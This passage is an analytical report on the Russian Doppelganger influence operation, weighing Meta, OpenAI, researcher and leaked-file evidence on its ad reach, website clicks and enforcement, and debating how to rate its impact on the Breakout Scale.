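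Meta stated that Doppelganger no longer had any invented brands on its apps, but OpenAI described a Facebook Group and Page named after Grenzezank. Timing may explain the discrepancy. OpenAI's investigation covered about three months and the case study doesn't date the Facebook posts, so Meta could have removed the Group and Page before it published its report. Meta may also have missed them.

Meta also reported that the operators had stopped trying to share links on its apps in April but kept adding articles to their websites. This puzzled its investigators, who thought the sites might still be getting visitors from elsewhere. X was an obvious candidate because the operators were posting disguised links there in the same months, but OpenAI had no figures for how many people clicked on them.

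## Later evidence on how far Doppelganger reached

Meta and OpenAI judged Doppelganger mostly by followers, likes, replies and shares, which leave out anyone who saw an ad or read a fake article without reacting. From 2024 onwards, researchers, an intelligence service and a leak from the Social Design Agency provided some of the missing figures on ad views and website visits, but none of this evidence measures whether Doppelganger changed people's opinions.

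### Tens of millions of ad views

In April 2024 Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin, of the non-profit research group AI Forensics, reported in *No Embargo In Sight* that 3,826 pro-Russian ads had reached more than 38 million accounts in France and Germany since the previous August. Earlier investigators had mostly searched for such ads by hand. From August 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act required Meta to list every ad aimed at people in the EU in its public ad library, not only those labelled political. The team trained a language model to recognise political ads, ran it on 30 million ads and looked for groups of pages running copies, translations or rewordings of the same text. They concluded that the operation was five to ten times bigger than earlier researchers had found.

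The 38 million figure adds up the reach of each ad, so someone who saw forty of the ads counts forty times. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian disinformation campaign targets Facebook users ahead of EU elections* nonetheless presents it as 38 million French and German users. A safer figure is the average reach per ad, about 10,000 accounts. In the biggest German wave, from 12 to 30 November 2023, the operators ran 463 ads attacking the government and its support for Ukraine, with a combined reach of 1.7 million.

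Meta never published how often it displayed the 2022 ads, but leaked files from the Social Design Agency contain some of the figures. The Süddeutsche Zeitung and the news outlet Delfi Estonia obtained thousands of these files in 2024. For *Influence by Design*, Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) analysed 480 screenshots that the firm's staff had taken of Facebook's ad management tool. Between May and July 2022, the ads in the screenshots had at least 15.2 million impressions and brought at least 74,000 clicks to the operation's websites. They cost about $48,000, less than half of the $105,000 that Meta reported for the whole network.

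Meta said in 2022 that it had stopped the operation before it could gain a large audience, which is hard to reconcile with 15 million impressions. However, only about one impression in 200 led to a click. The click rate doesn't show how many people took in the message, because many of the later ads were cartoons that could be understood without clicking. One from November 2023 showed German taxpayers throwing money into a grave marked "Ukrainian Army".

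The cartoons also let outsiders check Meta's claim about who was behind the ads, which it had made in December 2022 without explaining how it knew. The researchers matched 76 of the firm's cartoons to 360 Doppelganger ads. Three of the cartoons appeared in ads on the day the firm's artists made them, and it is difficult to see how anyone else could have got them that quickly.

The researchers had no click data for August 2023 to October 2024, so they applied the 2022 click rate to the ads from that period that contained links. They estimate 192,000 clicks in the body of their report but 123,000 in its summary, and don't explain the difference. Both estimates are shaky because the operators were garbling their text by mid-2024 to get past Meta's filters, and people may well have clicked less often on ads they could barely read.

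### Visits to the websites

In July 2024, Bavaria's domestic intelligence service (BayLfV) obtained data from infrastructure that the operators had been using for 14 months, according to its summary, *Doppelgänger*. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022), an archive that the group has kept updating, lists totals of 828,842 clicks across 7,983 campaigns.

That is about 2,000 clicks a day, spread over at least four countries, and about 100 per campaign. If each campaign was one fake article, as Qurium found in 2022, the average article drew about as many visits as a modest personal blog post. The data cover only two servers, so the total is probably higher. But clicks can include repeat visits, automated traffic and researchers checking the links, so there could be fewer readers than clicks.

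EU DisinfoLab also breaks the clicks down by country, with about 250,000 each for Germany and France, 181,000 for the United States and 149,000 for Ukraine. But Germany, France and Ukraine all come out at 111 clicks per campaign, which suggests that someone divided the total in proportion to the number of campaigns instead of counting the clicks in each country.

Some of the visitors must have come from X, where OpenAI had seen the operators post disguised links but had no data on clicks. Alliance4Europe's *Fool Me Once* followed 1,366 posts there from 4 to 28 June 2024, each from a different account. By the end of the month, the posts together had 4.66 million views, or about 3,400 each. Some had replies that looked authentic, whereas OpenAI had found that a typical post had none. Views on X aren't unique readers either, and an operation that fakes its shares can also inflate its views.

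Overall, the evidence supports the companies' claims about engagement but not about exposure. Doppelganger attracted few followers and little approval, but it showed its material to a great many Europeans, mainly by paying for distribution.

### Meta's updates after Nimmo left

Meta kept reporting on Doppelganger after Nimmo moved to OpenAI. In August 2024, Meta said it had removed more than 5,000 further accounts and Pages since May and was catching most of the ads before they ran or within hours. The operators had started to disguise their ads as lifestyle content. One offered Germans cheap recipes and linked to a fake Cosmopolitan article about how the war was raising food prices. Another warned French users against drinking wine to relieve stress and linked to a fake article from the magazine Sciences Humaines, which blamed French drinking on President Macron's alleged plans to send soldiers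 to Ukraine. The operators often forgot to include the link they told readers to click.

The ad studies make Meta's enforcement look much weaker. Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin found that Meta had acted against fewer than 20% of the ads in their sample. Both accounts could be accurate, because Meta counted attempts, including ads that nobody saw, while the researchers could find only ads in the public library. Catching an ad within hours may not help much, since one ad that cost less than $100 reached more than 4,130 German users in a day.

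If Meta's blocking was wearing the operation down, the reach of the ads that got through should have fallen. Bouchaud and colleagues estimated spending from that reach, using 2022 prices, and their estimates rise instead:

| Period | Estimated ad spending | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August to September 2023 | $35,381 | $786 |
| October to December 2023 | $78,373 | $852 |
| January to March 2024 | $87,173 | $958 |
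| April to July 2024 | $129,689 | $1,063 |

Some of the increase may have come from the researchers getting better at finding the ads, but there is no sign of a decline before the summer of 2024. All of this spending came after the EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency, so Meta was apparently taking money from a sanctioned company.

The best evidence that Meta's blocking had an effect comes from the operators. The firm's staff complained in minutes from June 2024 that political advertising on Facebook was "completely disabled". They said they could no longer advertise in Germany at all, but still saw loopholes in France, Poland and Italy, and that videos of cats were doing well. The researchers knew of no ban on political ads in those countries at the time, so the staff were probably describing Meta's blocking.

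By February 2025 Meta was reporting a "consistent low efficacy rate". The operators had stopped posting links on its apps and were trying to run images with a few words and no link. In mid-November they had also stopped targeting the United States, Ukraine and Poland on those apps. But Meta acknowledged that Doppelganger was running at higher volumes elsewhere. Also in February, DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) described Doppelganger and a related operation, Undercut, posting in nine languages on four platforms, with thousands of accounts on X alone. Meta had made its own apps less useful to the operators, but its figures don't measure how many people they reached after moving to other platforms. Neither update includes the number of people who saw the ads that got through.

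### What the Social Design Agency counted as success

Nimmo's team at Meta suspected that the contractors were also trying to influence their clients, and the leaked files come close to confirming this. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, the firm worked under the Russian Presidential Administration. In September 2023 its monitoring team began collecting mentions of Doppelganger in the foreign press, and the most significant ones were to go into a report showcasing the firm's activities.

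In an undated internal document, the firm tried to measure the "degree of penetration" of Russian propaganda in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. It started from Meta's report that Facebook had detected more than 40 million misinformation posts in Europe in the first half of 2023, 7.4 million of them in France. Meta didn't say how many were the firm's work, so the firm picked one fact-checking organisation in each country and calculated what share of that organisation's entire output from January to September dealt with its own material. It concluded that the campaign was succeeding in France and Germany and recommended expanding it to Italy and Spain.

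The method is bad, and it favours the firm. Fact-checkers choose stories they think are worth debunking, so if a tenth of a French organisation's articles dealt with Doppelganger, it wouldn't follow that a tenth of the misinformation in France came from Doppelganger, or that anyone had believed it. The firm had more direct evidence in its own screenshots, which recorded clicks on each ad. It is less clear whether the writers meant to deceive anyone, since they could have believed their own numbers. Either way, the firm treated Western exposure of the operation as proof of success, and its conclusion supported giving it more work.

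EU DisinfoLab refers readers to the political scientist Thomas Rid on how Russian propagandists exploit excessive coverage of their supposed successes. Rid's 2024 essay on the subject, *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, argues that the propagandists mislead the Kremlin as well as targeting the West. Meta's researchers had reached a similar view by August 2024, writing that Doppelganger seemed to have gained far more from its notoriety than from deceiving people.

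This is awkward for anyone who publishes takedown reports, including Nimmo. A contractor could tell a client that Nimmo's team called Doppelganger the largest Russian operation since 2017, and leave out the team's finding that it achieved little.

Not publishing findings about the campaign would have been worse, though. Meta started its investigation in 2022 because German journalists had published theirs. Other companies can use Meta's public list of more than 6,000 technical indicators, mostly web addresses, to block the same sites. Outsiders could test Meta's claims only because researchers had published ways of recognising the ads. Exposure can also disrupt an operation directly. On its page *Russische Desinformation*, CORRECTIV credits its own reporting with bringing the campaign to a standstill and causing panic among the operators, although the standstill can't have lasted.

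The better remedy is to publish impact figures along with the exposure, because "about 100 clicks per campaign" is much less useful to a contractor than "largest Russian operation." Meta advised in August 2024 against amplifying such operations without context or evidence of impact, but left its own ad impressions out of the same report.

### Rating the whole operation

An investigator rating all of Doppelganger's activity, not just the part that involved OpenAI's models, would first have to decide how to treat its ads. The Breakout Scale is of little help here because it measures how content spreads, and an advertiser can pay to reach a million people without anyone sharing the ad.

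*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale misses operations that don't seek wide exposure, and OpenAI has run into this problem. In a report on the operation behind an X account named Focus Lens News, OpenAI put the "public-facing part" at the low end of Category Two but said it had too little evidence to assess the operation's social engineering and other covert activity. An operator who wins over one official in private messages may achieve more than a troll farm with a million views, but would rate very low on the scale. The scale also doesn't measure any effect the Social Design Agency had on its client, which may have been its most important audience.

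Nimmo claims to measure only "potential impact". A stricter objection is that only changed behaviour shows an effect, so all the categories below Six measure the wrong thing, but investigators who waited for proof of changed behaviour would have almost nothing to report. For Doppelganger, almost the only change in behaviour that anyone has counted is clicking on an ad, which is a very small one.

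The ratings of October 2026 show that an operation can rate highly without reaching a large audience. The Russian operation that received a Five is called Dark Clark in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, after Mia Clark, the fake head of a supposed Latin American think tank. Johnson reported that the think tank's local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. During protests in Bolivia, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government issued a denial. The Iranian operation received a Four for placing almost 100 articles by invented journalists in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Many of those articles drew few comments or reactions.

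OpenAI cited official denials and fact-checks as evidence of Dark Clark's impact. A government that denies a rumour brings it to more people, so this is a reasonable use of Category Five. It also means Doppelganger as a whole should probably rate above Category Two, at least at its peaks.

Several governments have responded to Doppelganger. In June 2023 France publicly exposed a fake copy of its foreign ministry's website that announced an invented tax to pay for aid to Ukraine, and it won control of the web address that October. The EU sanctioned the two firms in 2023. The United States did the same in 2024, and Britain sanctioned the Social Design Agency that year. The German Federal Foreign Office published a technical analysis, *Germany Targeted by the Pro-Russian Disinformation Campaign “Doppelgänger”* (2024). In September 2024 the US Justice Department filed an affidavit on the operation's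 organisation and goals, and US authorities seized sites aimed at Germany. In May 2025 Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency published an assessment of what the Social Design Agency could do beyond Doppelganger.

The EU's sanctions should not put Doppelganger in Category Six, even though that category, read literally, includes triggering a policy response. The EU imposed sanctions because it had discovered a covert operation, and it would have had the same reason if no one had read the articles. If sanctions counted, any government that punished an influence operation would raise the operation's score, and the contractor could report the higher score as a success.

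A fairer test is whether officials were responding to a story or to the discovery of the operation behind it. France's exposure of the fake ministry site is a borderline case, similar to Bolivia's denial, and might justify a Five. The blue Stars of David that appeared on buildings in Paris in the autumn of 2023 are another borderline case. According to EU DisinfoLab, the French authorities found more than a thousand bots linked to RRN spreading pictures of the graffiti on X. The pictures caused a public controversy, but the graffiti might have done so without the bots.

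The case for Category Three is stronger. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around a fake institution and put it at the low end of Category Three, even though most of its posts got few views, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes. Doppelganger paid for reach on Facebook in several countries, got authentic-looking replies on X, and occasionally had its articles shared by German pages. That seems enough for Category Three by OpenAI's recent standards, and one or two moments in France may have rated higher. Most of its individual posts would still rate One or Two.

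### Doppelganger in 2026

Doppelganger still appears to be active. Meta's August 2026 *Adversarial Threat Report* devotes several pages to its "changing operations", under a heading that suggests the operators have moved beyond brute force. The Insider reported that Germany's domestic intelligence service warned of short videos imitating well-known news outlets before the German state and local elections of September 2026, but linked them to Matryoshka, a separate Russian bot network. Researchers have not yet established how closely the two operations are connected.

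Nimmo doesn't seem to have revised his view of Doppelganger, which he rated a Two in May 2024. He was still using the scale in June 2026, when his report for OpenAI gave ratings of One and Two to campaigns that tried to exploit American opposition to data centres, according to CyberScoop. Neither that report nor the one on Dark Clark deals with Doppelganger.
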